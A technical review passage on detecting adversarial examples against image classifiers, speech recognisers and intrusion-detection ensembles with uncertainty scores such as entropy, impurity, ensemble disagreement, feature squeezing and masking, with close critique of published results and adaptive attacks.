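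The success of the median surprised Pizarro and colleagues, who wrote that it "remains to be understood". In a vocabulary of 1,000 tokens, the median probability is tiny because it belongs to a token almost unrelated to the sound. It rises when the classifier gives more probability to the hundreds of irrelevant tokens. If an attack's noise has this effect, that would explain the median's success, but this is a guess.

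Gini impurity was not among the six. It falls between entropy and maximum probability, so its average over time would probably have had an AUROC between their 0.987 and 0.962.

### From scores to detectors

Pizarro and colleagues built three kinds of detector from these scores. The simplest follows Däubener and colleagues in fitting a normal distribution, or Gaussian, to one score on clean recordings. If $\mu$ is the mean of the clean scores and $\sigma$ their standard deviation, a recording is more suspicious the larger the value of

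$$\frac{|s - \mu|}{\sigma}$$

where $s$ is its own score. The detector is therefore two-sided. For most of the tests they used the median probability averaged over time.

The second detector takes a majority vote among the three, five, seven or nine best Gaussian detectors. The third is a small neural network with three layers of 72 nodes, which takes all the characteristics as input. Unlike the Gaussian detectors, it has to learn from examples of attacks, and its training set contained 80 clean recordings and 80 Carlini-Wagner attacks. Even this detector added only about 20 milliseconds per recording.

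The seven recognisers covered three kinds of architecture across English, German, Italian and Mandarin. For each one, the experimenters compared 100 test clips of up to five seconds with 100 attacked versions. They used two targeted attacks. The Carlini-Wagner attack for audio searches for the quietest noise that makes the recogniser output the attacker's chosen sentence, and the psychoacoustic attack then reshapes this noise so that people are less likely to hear it. Both attacks almost always produced the chosen sentence.

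The other three attacks (PGD, the genetic attack and the Kenansville attack) were untargeted, so any wrong transcript counted as a success. The genetic attack searches for a harmful change without using gradients. The Kenansville attack removes the weaker frequencies from the recording.

| Attack | Word error rate caused | AUROC, Gaussian | AUROC, neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner | Target reached almost always | 0.989 | 0.989 |
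| Psychoacoustic | Target reached almost always | 0.990 | 0.988 |
| PGD | 90% to 126% | 0.866 | 0.796 |
| Genetic | 18% to 44% | 0.597 | 0.694 |
| Kenansville | 41% to 74% | 0.898 | 0.919 |

The word error rate is the number of words substituted, deleted or inserted, divided by the number of words in the reference text, so insertions can push it above 100%.

Two older methods did worse on the Carlini-Wagner attack. Noise flooding, which measures how much random noise it takes to change the transcript, had an AUROC of 0.896. A method that compares the transcript of part of a recording with that of the whole recording had an AUROC of 0.953. When the clean clips contained background noise, the Gaussian's AUROC fell from 0.989 to 0.970.

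### Why the untargeted attacks were harder to detect

The high scores on targeted attacks fit the pattern for images. The Carlini-Wagner attack keeps lowering the limit on the noise as long as the recogniser still outputs the target sentence, so its adversarial examples tend to lie close to a decision boundary. The psychoacoustic attack starts from these examples.

The genetic attack altered only 31% of words on average, so most time steps in the recording may look normal, and averaging over all of them would hide the few that don't. Failed attacks are a weaker explanation, because about 15% of the genetic attacks left the transcript without an error, compared with about 12% of the Kenansville attacks, which had a far higher AUROC.

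Kenansville damages the recording itself by removing part of the signal. The removed part often carries about as much energy as the speech that remains, so the recogniser has little evidence for any token. The broken characters in the text experiments had a similar effect.

The PGD results are the hardest to explain. PGD changed more words than Kenansville, yet the average AUROC for detecting it was slightly lower, ranging from 0.75 on one English recogniser to 0.998 on another. PGD may have made some recognisers confident in the wrong tokens, as it does with image classifiers. But the Gaussian detector flags deviations in either direction, so its AUROC doesn't show whether the attack raised or lowered the uncertainty.

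### What voting added

Each detector needs a threshold before it can vote. Pizarro and colleagues chose thresholds on validation data so that each detector missed at most 1% of Carlini-Wagner attacks where possible, provided that it still accepted at least half of the clean clips. This method requires examples of attacks, so the Gaussian detector loses the advantage of being set up without them. It also allows false alarm rates of up to 50% on the validation data.

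| Detector | Accuracy, targeted attacks | Accuracy, untargeted attacks | Untargeted attacks missed | Clean clips flagged in the untargeted tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One Gaussian | 91.6% | 69.5% | 49% | 12% |
| Vote of three | 91.5% | 73.1% | 43% | 10% |
| Vote of five | 91.2% | 73.5% | 42% | 11% |
| Vote of seven | 90.6% | 72.7% | 42% | 13% |
| Vote of nine | 90.0% | 72.4% | 41% | 14% |
| Neural network | 92.6% | 69.1% | 15% | 47% |

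The last column comes from adding up the detailed results for each recogniser. It differs sharply from the "false positive rates" of 41% to 49% that the paper gives for the Gaussian and the votes. In the detailed results, a "positive" is a clean clip that the detector accepts, so a "false positive" is an attack that it accepts. These rates therefore measure missed attacks, not false alarms.

On this reading, the single Gaussian caught over 99% of the targeted attacks, and nearly all of its errors were false alarms. It flagged 12% of clean clips on average, with rates from 0% to 33% depending on the recogniser. A voice assistant that rejected 12% of legitimate commands would be hard to use. With background noise, the average false alarm rate rose to 20%.

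The neural network's low miss rate on untargeted attacks came with false alarms on almost half of the clean clips. Its threshold also seems to have changed between tests. On the Mandarin transformer, the network flagged 2% of the clean clips in the Kenansville attack test and 51% of the same clips in the genetic attack test.

Voting made no useful difference on targeted attacks, probably because the nine detectors measure similar things. Each uses an average or extreme of entropy or of the median, maximum or minimum probability, so they all summarise how concentrated the same distributions are. None uses a divergence between successive steps. If a noisy clean recording raises all of these scores together, a majority will flag it just as a single detector would. This explanation is an inference, because Pizarro and colleagues do not report how often the detectors misclassified the same recordings.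 The detectors added later were also individually weaker, which could explain the slow decline from three votes to nine.

The overlap can't be complete, because voting helped a lot on some recognisers. On the Mandarin transformer, the single Gaussian caught 66 of 100 PGD attacks, while the vote of three caught all 100 with fewer false alarms. On the English recogniser with a recurrent network and a language model, the vote of seven cut false alarms on clean clips from 33% to 5%. The averaged median probability was a poor choice for that recogniser, with an AUROC of about 0.95, while the highest maximum probability reached 0.995. Voting protects against relying on the wrong score, although choosing the best score for each recogniser on validation data might do the same.

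Most of the gain on untargeted attacks came from PGD, where the average detection rate rose from 57% with one detector to 70% with five voting together. On the genetic attack, the rate rose only from 23% to 28%, even though one of the five detectors used the maximum of entropy over time. Averaging over unaffected steps therefore can't be the only reason that attack is hard to detect.

On the English transformer, the single Gaussian caught none of the 100 PGD attacks, although its AUROC was 0.75. Its threshold was very lenient. It still caught every Carlini-Wagner attack on this recogniser without flagging any clean clip, because those attacks were very unlike clean speech, but the PGD attacks were subtler. A threshold set from clean data at a tolerated false alarm rate would have been stricter and might have caught some of the PGD attacks.

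### An attacker who aims for a normal score

Pizarro and colleagues also gave the attacker full knowledge of the detector. They started from successful Carlini-Wagner attacks and ran 1,000 more steps with a new objective,

$$(1 - \alpha)\, l + \alpha\, |\mu - s|$$

where $l$ is the original attack's loss, $s$ is the recording's score, $\mu$ is the average clean score and $\alpha$ is 0.3. The second term pulls the score towards the clean average. For the votes, they added up the same term for every score in the vote.

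With equal numbers of clean and attacked clips, guessing would be 50% accurate. Accuracy fell to 45.4% for the single Gaussian, 49.9% for the vote of three, 60.5% for the vote of nine and 54.1% for the neural network. The AUROC of the best single score for each recogniser dropped to between 0.25 and 0.43, which is below 0.5 because the attacked recordings ended up closer to the clean average than most clean recordings are. Much of the vote of nine's advantage came from one German recogniser, on which it was still 90% accurate.

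The adaptive attacks added much louder noise than the ordinary Carlini-Wagner attacks. The experimenters measured the noise by the segmental signal-to-noise ratio, which compares the energy of speech and noise in each short segment and averages the results in decibels. At 20 decibels the speech has 100 times the energy of the noise, and at 0 they are equal. The ordinary attacks averaged 15 to 32 decibels, depending on the recogniser, and the adaptive ones averaged −12 to 4.

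Because the noise is this loud, Pizarro and colleagues could also check for attacks by removing frequencies above 7 kilohertz, applying a denoising algorithm, and comparing the transcripts before and after. A clean recording should keep roughly the same transcript, while an attack that depends on the noise should no longer produce the attacker's sentence. The comparison raised average accuracy to 92% or 93% for the attacks on the single Gaussian, depending on whether they compared words or characters, and to about 97% for those on the neural network. Accuracy was about two percentage points lower when the clean clips had background noise. For the Mandarin transformer, it was only 75% on the attacks on the single Gaussian.

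The attacker in this test knew half of the defence but did not know about the filter, so the recovered accuracy applies only to an attacker with that partial knowledge. *Detecting Audio Attacks on ASR Systems with Dropout Uncertainty* (2020), which built another early detector from the uncertainty that random dropout produces, had already shown that the Carlini-Wagner attack can be extended to survive denoising.

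Pizarro and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks either remain detectable or become noisy enough to filter out. Their own appendix contains exceptions. In one variant, the attacker pulled two scores towards normal at once, the average median probability and the average Kullback-Leibler divergence. On three of the seven recognisers, this reduced detection to about the level of guessing with only a little extra noise:

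| Recogniser | Signal-to-noise ratio, ordinary attack | Signal-to-noise ratio, adaptive attack | AUROC, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandarin, wav2vec | 22.2 dB | 21.9 dB | 0.52 |
| German, wav2vec | 20.6 dB | 17.6 dB | 0.44 |
| Mandarin, transformer | 31.9 dB | 27.6 dB | 0.53 |

On the other four attacks, the AUROC was between 0.76 and 0.87. The filter check was reported only for the louder attacks, so it is unclear whether filtering would catch these quieter ones.

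### The 2026 follow-up

Pizarro, Narasimhan and colleagues (2026), two of whom worked on the earlier study, retested the entropy score in *Precision-Varying Prediction (PVP)* and found an easier way to evade it. They averaged the entropy over time on twelve English recognisers, including versions of OpenAI's Whisper. Against the two targeted attacks, the AUROC was between 0.94 and 0.99 on all twelve. The earlier result holds for these newer recognisers, at least when the attacker ignores the detector. The researchers did not repeat the untargeted attacks.

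A second proposed score runs the recogniser at three levels of numerical precision, which differ in how finely the computer rounds its calculations, and averages the word error rates between each pair of transcripts. Clean speech gives nearly the same text each time, while an attack tuned to one precision often fails at another. This score alone was usually weaker than entropy. On three German recognisers, entropy had an AUROC of 0.95 or 0.96, and a Gaussian fitted to both scores together reached 0.98 or 0.99.

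They then attacked each detector using knowledge of how it worked. Every attack produced the chosen sentence. Ordinary Carlini-Wagner attacks on these recognisers had signal-to-noise ratios of 19 to 20 decibels.

| Detector | Signal-to-noise ratio of the adaptive attack | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Precision score | 17.4 to 18.8 dB | 0.47 to 0.48 |
| Average entropy | 14.5 to 15.3 dB | 0.68 to 0.70 |
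| Both scores together | 8.4 to 10.1 dB | 0.63 to 0.64 |
| Average entropy at all three precisions | −0.5 to 3.6 dB | 0.47 to 0.53 |

To reduce the entropy detector's AUROC to about 0.69, the attacker had to raise the noise by only 4 or 5 decibels, far less than in the main adaptive test of DistriBlock. The combined detectors were no better at recognising the attacks made against them, but they forced the attacker to add much more noise. Pizarro, Narasimhan and colleagues argue that people would easily hear this noise. That would protect a system only if someone were listening, so a voice assistant in an empty room would need an automatic check for noise.

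## Scoring the outputs of several models or several altered copies

Running several models on an input, or one model on several altered copies of it, gives more than one output distribution. The extra outputs can reveal an attack that isn't apparent from a single output, because a wrong label that one network gives with 99% probability may change when a different network classifies the input or when the input is slightly blurred.

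### Splitting the impurity of an averaged output

Suppose an ensemble has $N$ members, and member $n$ gives class $i$ the probability $p_{n,i}$. Write $\bar p_i$ for the average of these probabilities over the members and $\mathrm{Var}_i$ for their variance. The average of a set of squares equals the square of the average plus the variance, so

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_n p_{n,i}^2 = \bar p_i^2 + \mathrm{Var}_i$$

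Summing over the classes, subtracting both sides from 1 and rearranging gives

$$1 - \sum_i \bar p_i^2 = \frac{1}{N}\sum_n \Big(1 - \sum_i p_{n,i}^2\Big) + \sum_i \mathrm{Var}_i$$

The impurity of the averaged output equals the members' mean impurity plus the summed variance of their class probabilities. The summed variance measures how much the members disagree and is zero when they all return the same distribution.

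Suppose two members output (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9). Each output has an impurity of 0.18, while their average, (0.5, 0.5), has an impurity of 0.50. In each class, both probabilities are 0.4 away from the average, so the variance is 0.16 per class and 0.32 in total. The 0.50 is the sum of 0.18 from the individual outputs and 0.32 from the variance between them. If both members had output (0.5, 0.5), the average would have been the same, but all of its impurity would have come from the individual outputs. A detector that uses only the average can't distinguish these cases.

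Entropy splits in the same way:

$$H(\bar p) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_n H(p_n) + I$$

The first term on the right is the expected entropy, and $I$ is the mutual information that Däubener and colleagues tried on speech. In the example, the split is 0.693 = 0.325 + 0.368 nats. With two members, $I$ is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between their outputs. *Introducing an Improved Information-Theoretic Measure of Predictive Uncertainty* (2023) credits this split to Houlsby and colleagues and describes a parallel one for variance. Researchers often call the expected entropy aleatoric uncertainty (uncertainty that comes from the data) and the mutual information epistemic uncertainty (uncertainty about which model is right).

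The two splits are closely related. Replacing the weight $-\log p$ in entropy with its approximation $1 - p$, the weight in impurity, turns mutual information into the summed variance. Smith and Gal used this approximation in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection* to explain why the variance of the class probabilities, a rather ad hoc score, had worked in earlier detectors. *Minimum Uncertainty Based Detection of Adversaries in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) uses the same approximation.

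### What each part catches

The members' mean impurity is high when each member spreads its probability over several labels. This happens with ambiguous clean inputs, such as a digit that could be a 1 or a 7, and with attacks that stop near a decision boundary the members share. Disagreement is high when the members put most of their probability on different labels. This tends to happen on inputs unlike the training data, because training did not make the members' outputs agree there.

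Smith and Gal compared entropy with mutual information, which measures disagreement, by blending pairs of handwritten digits from different classes. They mixed the pixels of some pairs, which gives an image unlike any real digit. They blended others inside an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs images, to get a plausible digit of an ambiguous class. Entropy was high for both kinds of blend, but mutual information rose clearly only for the pixel mixtures. Disagreement should therefore cause fewer false alarms than entropy on clean images that are merely hard to classify.

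Some invented outputs for five networks and two classes show how this applies to attacks:

| Outputs of the five members | Impurity of the average | Mean impurity | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean image, all 99% sure of the right label | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0 |
| All split 50:50 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0 |
| Attack makes one member 99% sure of the wrong label | 0.327 | 0.020 | 0.307 |
| Attack makes all five 99% sure of the wrong label | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0 |

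When the attack fools only one member, that member's impurity is as low as on a clean image, but its disagreement with the other members reveals the attack. When the attack transfers to every member, all three numbers match those of the clean image.

An attacker can produce the case in the last row without knowing about the detector. The impurity of the averaged output is the sum of the mean impurity and the disagreement. Neither part can be negative, so neither can exceed the total. Any attack that makes the averaged output confident in the wrong class therefore forces both to be low.

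### Which part detected attacks

Smith and Gal tested the two parts of the entropy on photographs of cats and dogs. They took a network trained on ImageNet, replaced its last layer, and added dropout before the new one. They ran each photograph through the network twenty times, with different neurons switched off each time, and used these passes as the ensemble. The clean set also included photographs with random noise added, so a detector couldn't succeed just by flagging noise.

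They attacked the dropout network with BIM, the single-step fast gradient method, and the momentum iterative method, which resembles BIM but carries over part of each step's direction into the next. The attacker could see the network but tried only to change the label, not to lower the mutual information. The AUROCs for successful attacks were:

| Attack and budget | Entropy, dropout switched off | Entropy, average of 20 passes | Mutual information |
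|---|---|---|---|
| BIM, 5 | 0.293 | 0.062 | 0.733 |
| BIM, 10 | 0.285 | 0.072 | 0.723 |
| Momentum iterative, 5 | 0.319 | 0.041 | 0.669 |
| Momentum iterative, 10 | 0.319 | 0.044 | 0.665 |
| Fast gradient, 5 | 0.490 | 0.465 | 0.497 |
| Fast gradient, 10 | 0.550 | 0.514 | 0.491 |

With only two classes, the entropy columns also give the AUROCs for impurity. The impurity of the output averaged over 20 passes would have been far worse than guessing at detecting the iterative attacks.

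Attacked images can have lower entropy than clean ones but higher mutual information, which is the part of the entropy that reflects disagreement among the outputs. For example, a typical clean photograph might have an entropy of 0.30 nats, of which 0.01 is mutual information, and an attacked one might have 0.05, of which 0.03 is mutual information. Smith and Gal suspect that the network found many of the clean photographs ambiguous, which would produce this pattern.

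An AUROC of 0.73 is still modest, and against the single-step attack mutual information did no better than guessing. One likely reason is that the 20 passes share almost the whole network, so an attack that fools one pass tends to fool the others. On handwritten digits, Smith and Gal found regions where a dropout network was confident about images that were essentially nonsense. Combining several dropout networks, each trained from a different random start, removed some of these regions. The speech results are consistent with this explanation, since mutual information worked well on five separate networks but failed on a single network with dropout.

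### Making the members differ

Separately trained networks can also make the same mistakes. Shalev, Adi and Keshet (2018), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Multiple Semantic Label Representations*, trained five networks on 645 ImageNet classes and attacked them with FGSM examples made for a sixth network of a different design, without access to the five. Flagging every image on which the five networks disagreed about the label caught 43.9% of the attacks, with 11.7% false alarms. A threshold on disagreement caught only 15.4% when false alarms were limited to 3%.

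Shalev and colleagues then made the members differ by giving them different targets. Five branches on a shared network each predicted a word embedding of the label (a list of numbers that represents the word's meaning) instead of class probabilities, and each branch used embeddings from a different source. At a 3% false alarm rate, this nearly doubled the detection rate to 28.6%, which is still low given that the attacker never saw the ensemble.

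Bagnall, Bunescu and Stewart (2017), in *Training Ensembles to Detect Adversarial Examples*, instead trained the members to disagree on anything other than clean data. For each training image $x$ with label $y$, they made a noisy copy $\tilde x$ and minimised

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_n \log p_{n,y}(x) \;+\; \lambda \,\frac{2}{N(N-1)} \sum_{n<m} \sum_i p_{n,i}(\tilde x)\, p_{m,i}(\tilde x)$$

The first term rewards correct answers on the clean image. The second penalises agreement between members on the noisy copy. Agreement is the chance that labels drawn from two members' outputs match. It is 0 if the two are certain of different labels, and 0.5 if both split evenly between the same two classes. The penalty therefore favours members that confidently disagree over members that are unsure between the same classes. It also tends to raise the impurity of the averaged output, which is one minus the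 average agreement over all pairs, including each member paired with itself.

Each member ranks the labels for an image, starting at 0 for the most likely. The detector adds up each label's ranks and uses the lowest total as the image's disagreement score. If three of five members rank "stop" first and two rank it second, its total is 2. Bagnall and colleagues set the threshold at 2 for handwritten digits and 5 for CIFAR-10.

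They tested five-member ensembles against attackers with different knowledge. The last column below combines their detection rates with their accuracy on accepted images.

| Attack on CIFAR-10 | What the attacker targeted | Images flagged | Images accepted with a wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 4.6% | 15% |
| FGSM | The members' labels | 99.8% | 0.2% |
| BIM | The members' labels | 48.8% | 50% |
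| DeepFool | The members' labels | 42.6% | 35% |
| Carlini-Wagner | The members' labels | 68.1% | 30% |
| Carlini-Wagner | Unaware of the ensemble | 6.4% | 47% |
| BIM | Labels and agreement, $\lambda = 0.27$ | 27.1% | 49% |
| BIM | Labels and agreement, $\lambda = 1$ | 7.9% | 37% |

The FGSM result is probably too optimistic, because Bagnall and colleagues chose the amount of training noise based on how well the ensemble detected FGSM. The training also made the ensemble sensitive to harmless noise. It flagged 39.2% of CIFAR-10 images with mild random noise, although its accuracy on them was only about five percentage points lower than on clean images.

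The ensemble flagged Carlini-Wagner examples hardly more often than clean images when the attacker didn't know about it. About half of the accepted examples had a wrong label, so the members largely agreed on those mistakes. When BIM targeted agreement among the members as well as the label, the detection rate fell from 48.8% to 27.1%, but the share of images accepted with a wrong label stayed at about half because the attack changed fewer labels. Giving agreement more weight lowered detection further and also made the attack less successful overall.

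### Which members agree

Counting votes ignores which members voted together. Windeatt (2022), in *Adversarial Detection by Approximation of Ensemble Boundary*, whose 2025 revision was for the journal *Neurocomputing*, uses this information in an ensemble of 21 small networks that each choose between two classes. Write $v_j$ for the vote of network $j$, coded as +1 or −1. The ensemble's decision score is

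$$d = w_0 + \sum_j w_j v_j + \sum_{j<k} w_{jk}\, v_j v_k$$

Each weight, called a Walsh coefficient, measures how closely a vote, or the product of two votes, matches the right label on training images. Without the last sum, the formula is an ordinary weighted vote. The last sum adds a weighted product for each of the 210 pairs of networks. The product is +1 when the pair agrees and −1 when it doesn't, so if one network votes against the other 20, 20 of the products become −1.

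Windeatt hypothesizes that an attack changes the shape of the decision boundary around an image, which would make the approximation behave differently there. The detector converts the scores to probabilities, then uses either the second-order score or the change in the score when the pairs are added. It flags an image if the result is below a threshold.

The tests used five pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, such as dogs and cats, and white-box attacks that were not designed to evade the detector. The figures below are averages for one class in each pair. Each is the share of clean images accepted, which equals the share of successful attacks flagged at the chosen threshold.

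| Attack | Walsh coefficients | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 91% | 81% |
| PGD | 90% | 67% |
| Universal perturbation (one change for all images) | 93% | 72% |
| FGSM | 92% | 79% |
| BIM | 90% | 76% |

With only two classes, ranking images by the size of the majority gives the same order as ranking them by the impurity of the vote shares. Knowing which networks agree therefore seems to provide a lot of information beyond impurity here.

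The figures are still optimistic, because Windeatt removed the clean images that the majority vote got wrong, which are often the ones with narrow majorities, and chose thresholds to suit each attack and pair of classes. Even so, a value of 90% means 10% false alarms. With the threshold chosen for DeepFool, most detection rates stayed above 80%, but the rate for BIM on trucks and cars fell to 55%. On five pairs of handwritten digits, the detector accepted over 98% of clean images and flagged over 98% of attacks. Windeatt did not try an adaptive attack but suggests that one could use a loss function that covers all the networks.

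### Feature squeezing

Using altered copies of an image avoids the need to train more networks. *Feature Squeezing* (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2017) simplifies an image in ways that should matter little to a correct classification but may remove an attacker's changes. One method reduces the number of colour levels. With only black and white, for example, a pixel of 0.1 that an attacker raises to 0.4 still rounds to 0. Another method replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood, which removes isolated altered pixels. A third averages similar patches from different parts of the image.

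The score is the distance between the output distribution $p$ for the original image and the distribution $q$ for the simplified copy:

$$\sum_i |p_i - q_i|$$

The L1 distance between a classifier's outputs for an image and for a simplified copy ranges from 0, when the outputs are identical, to 2, when the classifier is completely certain of a different label for each. If there are several simplified copies, the detector uses the largest distance. Like the summed variance of an ensemble's outputs, this distance measures disagreement, but between copies of an image instead of between models. With two classes and one copy, the two measures rank images in the same order. The outputs (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) have an L1 distance of 1.6 and a summed variance of 0.32.

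Xu and colleagues used clean images to set a threshold that gave at most 5% false alarms, then tested about 50 examples of each attack. The attacks were not designed to get around the squeezing. On CIFAR-10, the best combination used one simplification of each kind, so it needed four forward passes. Carlini-Wagner here refers to the $L_2$ version, and the ranges cover two choices of target class.

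| Attack | Average confidence in the wrong label | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 85% | 21% |
| BIM | 95% | 55% |
| DeepFool | 73% | 77% |
| JSMA | 40% to 43% | 84% to 88% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 97% to 98% | 100% |

The detection rate was 84.5% over eleven attacks on CIFAR-10, 85.9% over nine on ImageNet and 98.2% over ten on handwritten digits. The Carlini-Wagner result is the most useful for someone who already has an impurity score, because the classifier was more confident on these examples than on the average clean image (92%), so impurity would probably have missed them. FGSM made larger changes that remained after the simplification. Median smoothing raised the classifier's accuracy on FGSM images only from 15% to 38%.

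The threshold on CIFAR-10 was high, at 1.14, partly because smoothing also changes the labels of some clean images. If the classifier splits its probability evenly between two classes on an image, then gives the correct one a probability of 1 on the simplified copy, the distance is only 1. The image therefore passes, although its impurity of 0.5 would usually trigger an impurity detector.

An attacker who knows about the squeezing can search for changes that survive it. He, Wei and colleagues (2017) did so in *Adversarial Example Defenses* and found that the combined detector was no longer effective.

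### Sliding Mask Confidence Entropy

In November 2025, Li, Xu and colleagues, in *Deep learning models are vulnerable, but adversarial examples are even more vulnerable*, proposed covering parts of the image instead of simplifying it. The detector works in four steps:

1. Cover a small square in the top left corner of the image with a dark block and run the classifier.
2. Compute the entropy of the output, using logarithms to base 2.
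3. Move the block across and down the image, repeating the first two steps at each position.
4. Average the entropies and flag the image if the average is above a threshold, 0.1 bits by default.

With $n$ positions and output $p_{ij}$ for class $j$ at position $i$, the score is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(-\sum_j p_{ij}\log_2 p_{ij}\Big)$$

This score is the expected entropy from the split above, with masked copies in place of ensemble members. It omits the mutual information, the part of the entropy that measures how the label changes as the block moves, although Li and colleagues describe the score as capturing those changes. If the classifier labelled half the masked copies "cat" and the other half "dog", all with certainty, the score would be 0. Subtracting the score from the entropy of the averaged output would give the mutual information with no extra forward passes.

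They tested the detector on CIFAR-10 with ten attacks, none of which took the masks into account. The results for six of them, with a 7 by 7 block and a network that classified 96% of clean images correctly, were:

| Attack | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| JSMA | 97% | 5% | 96% |
| DeepFool | 95% | 15% | 90% |
| FGSM | 93% | 22% | 85.5% |
| PGD | 75% | 23% | 76% |
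| One-pixel attack | 77% | 30% | 73.5% |
| BIM | 81% | 56% | 62.5% |

The false alarm rates follow from the published precision and detection rates. Guessing would give an accuracy of 50%. Li and colleagues chose the best threshold for each attack, which a defender can't do. Even so, the false alarm rate was as low as 5% only for JSMA.

The average detection accuracy over the ten attacks was 81% with the 7 by 7 block and 79% with 3 by 3 or 9 by 9 blocks. The quality of the classifier had a larger effect than block size. The average fell to 65% with a version of the same network that classified 80.8% of images correctly, probably because a weaker classifier is uncertain about more clean images.

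Li and colleagues compare the detector's 76% accuracy on PGD with about 47% for adversarial training. These figures measure different things, because an adversarially trained classifier has to pick the right label out of ten, while the detector only has to tell clean images from attacked ones. A comparison with the entropy of the classifier's output on the unmasked image would have been more useful, since that entropy takes one forward pass to compute and may account for much of the detector's result on DeepFool and JSMA.

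The masks take many more passes, and the number depends on how far the block moves each time, which the paper doesn't specify. On a 32 by 32 image, a 7 by 7 block has 26 positions in each direction if it moves one pixel at a time, so the classifier must run 676 times. If the block moves seven pixels at a time, 16 runs are enough. Either way, masking takes more computation than Kalita and Singh's consistency score, which needs seven passes and does count changes of label.

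## Combining the score with other detectors

An impurity score can miss adversarial examples that the classifier labels with high confidence. A second detector can catch them if it measures something else, such as how far an input lies from the training data. A rule then merges the scores into one decision, and the combination has to catch more attacks than the impurity score alone at the same total false alarm rate.

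### Merging decisions

The combined detector can flag an input if any of its members flags it, if a majority do, or if all of them do. Suppose three detectors each flag 5% of clean inputs and miss 40% of attacks, and their errors are independent:

| Rule | False alarms | Missed attacks | Rate each detector may use for a total of 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One detector alone | 5% | 40% | 5% |
| Any of the three | 14.3% | 6.4% | 1.7% |
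| Majority | 0.7% | 35.2% | 13.5% |
| All three | 0.01% | 78.4% | 36.8% |

The rules have different false alarm rates, so the first two columns of figures can't show which is best. Holding the total false alarm rate at 5% requires much stricter thresholds under the "any" rule and allows much looser ones under the "all" rule. The best rule then depends on how quickly each detector's detection rate falls as its threshold tightens.

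If two independent detectors each have a 5% false-alarm rate, the "any" rule, which flags an input when either detector does, has a rate of $1 - 0.95^2 = 9.75\%$. Keeping the total at 5% requires setting each detector near 2.5%. This is safe even if the detectors aren't independent, because the combined rate can't exceed the sum of the two. If they tend to flag the same clean inputs, the total will be below 5%, and the builder can allow each a higher rate. The simplest method is to calibrate the whole rule at once by converting each score to its percentile among clean inputs, taking the higher percentile for each input, and setting one threshold on that value.

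Suppose at these stricter thresholds one detector misses 40% of attacks and the other 50%. If the misses are independent, 20% of attacks escape both. If the second detector misses every attack the first one misses, 40% escape both, and the first detector would do better alone with its threshold back at 5%. The individual miss rates are the same in both cases, so the builder has to measure how many attacks escape both detectors.

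The gain therefore depends on the detectors missing different attacks. For example, impurity might catch 90% of attacks that stop at the boundary and 2% of confident ones, while a consistency check catches 30% and 80%. If their misses are independent, the "any" rule misses 7% of the boundary attacks and about 20% of the confident ones. A majority vote with entropy as a third detector misses about 98% of the confident attacks, because entropy nearly always agrees with impurity and the two outvote the consistency check. The votes in DistriBlock probably gained little on targeted attacks for a similar reason.

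### Merging scores

A weighted sum keeps information that a vote discards, so two moderately suspicious scores can add up to an alarm. But a low score can also offset a high one. If two percentiles have equal weight and the threshold is 0.9, an input at the 5th percentile for impurity and the 99.9th for distance from the training data scores only 0.52 and passes.

The scores also need a common scale. Min-max scaling subtracts the lowest value and divides by the range, so one extreme score can squeeze all the others into a narrow band. Percentiles avoid this, but a score just beyond the clean range gets the same percentile as one far beyond it.

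A trained classifier, such as logistic regression or a small neural network, can learn the weights. A network can also learn that both very low and very high impurity are suspicious. Unlike a vote, a trained classifier needs examples of attacks, and it may not work on attacks missing from those examples.

### AMDS: entropy, disagreement and distance

Intrusion detection systems classify network flows, which are records of connections, as benign or as a type of intrusion. In *AMDS*, Olukola and Rahimi (2026) built a combined detector for such a system. They trained six classifiers (a decision tree, a random forest, two boosted-tree models, logistic regression and a small neural network) on a data set with 77 features and seven classes.

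Their suspicion score is

$$s = \alpha \hat H + \beta \hat D + \gamma \hat A$$

where $\hat H$ is the entropy of the ensemble's output, $\hat D$ is the disagreement among its members, and $\hat A$ is the Mahalanobis distance of the flow's features from benign training traffic. Min-max scaling puts all three between 0 and 1, and the weights sum to 1. The disagreement is the summed variance from the impurity split, divided by the number of classes.

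Five of the tested attacks try to change the label: FGSM, two versions of PGD, Carlini-Wagner, and SPSA, which estimates gradients from queries. Two cruder attacks shift the data instead. Injection adds random noise to each feature, and morphing moves every feature by 5% of its standard deviation.

The system can weight the signals in three ways. It can use one generic set of weights for all attacks (0.163 for entropy, 0.333 for disagreement and 0.504 for distance) or a separate set for each attack. The third method has two stages, and first uses the scaled distance to predict the category of attack. If the distance is above 0.5, the system then applies the average weights for the shifting attacks. Otherwise, it applies the average weights for the gradient attacks.

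| Attack | Entropy weight | Disagreement weight | Distance weight | AUROC, generic | AUROC, attack-specific | AUROC, two-stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.260 | 0.528 | 0.212 | 0.545 | 0.743 | 0.943 |
| PGD, $L_\infty$ | 0.269 | 0.465 | 0.267 | 0.552 | 0.759 | 0.943 |
| PGD, $L_2$ | – | – | – | 0.218 | 0.502 | 0.885 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.306 | 0.434 | 0.261 | 0.565 | 0.748 | 0.945 |
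| SPSA | 0.293 | 0.448 | 0.259 | 0.551 | 0.758 | 0.943 |
| Injection | 0.433 | 0.360 | 0.207 | 0.652 | 0.896 | 0.966 |
| Morphing | 0.454 | 0.013 | 0.533 | 0.967 | 0.988 | 0.971 |
| Average | | | | 0.579 | 0.771 | 0.942 |

On these figures, disagreement matters most for gradient attacks, entropy for injection, and distance for morphing. Olukola and Rahimi report that no single signal was adequate, with AUROCs from 0.138 to 0.549. But reversing a score with an AUROC of 0.138 gives 0.862, so at least one signal was highly informative in the opposite direction to the one they assumed, and a weighted sum with positive weights can't use that information.

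### Do the AMDS figures hold up?

Several of the published results contradict each other. The paper reports an AUROC of 0.971 for the generic weights, but their average AUROC over the seven attacks is 0.579. Pooling the attacks can't explain the difference, because the AUROC for any single attack is at most 0.967.

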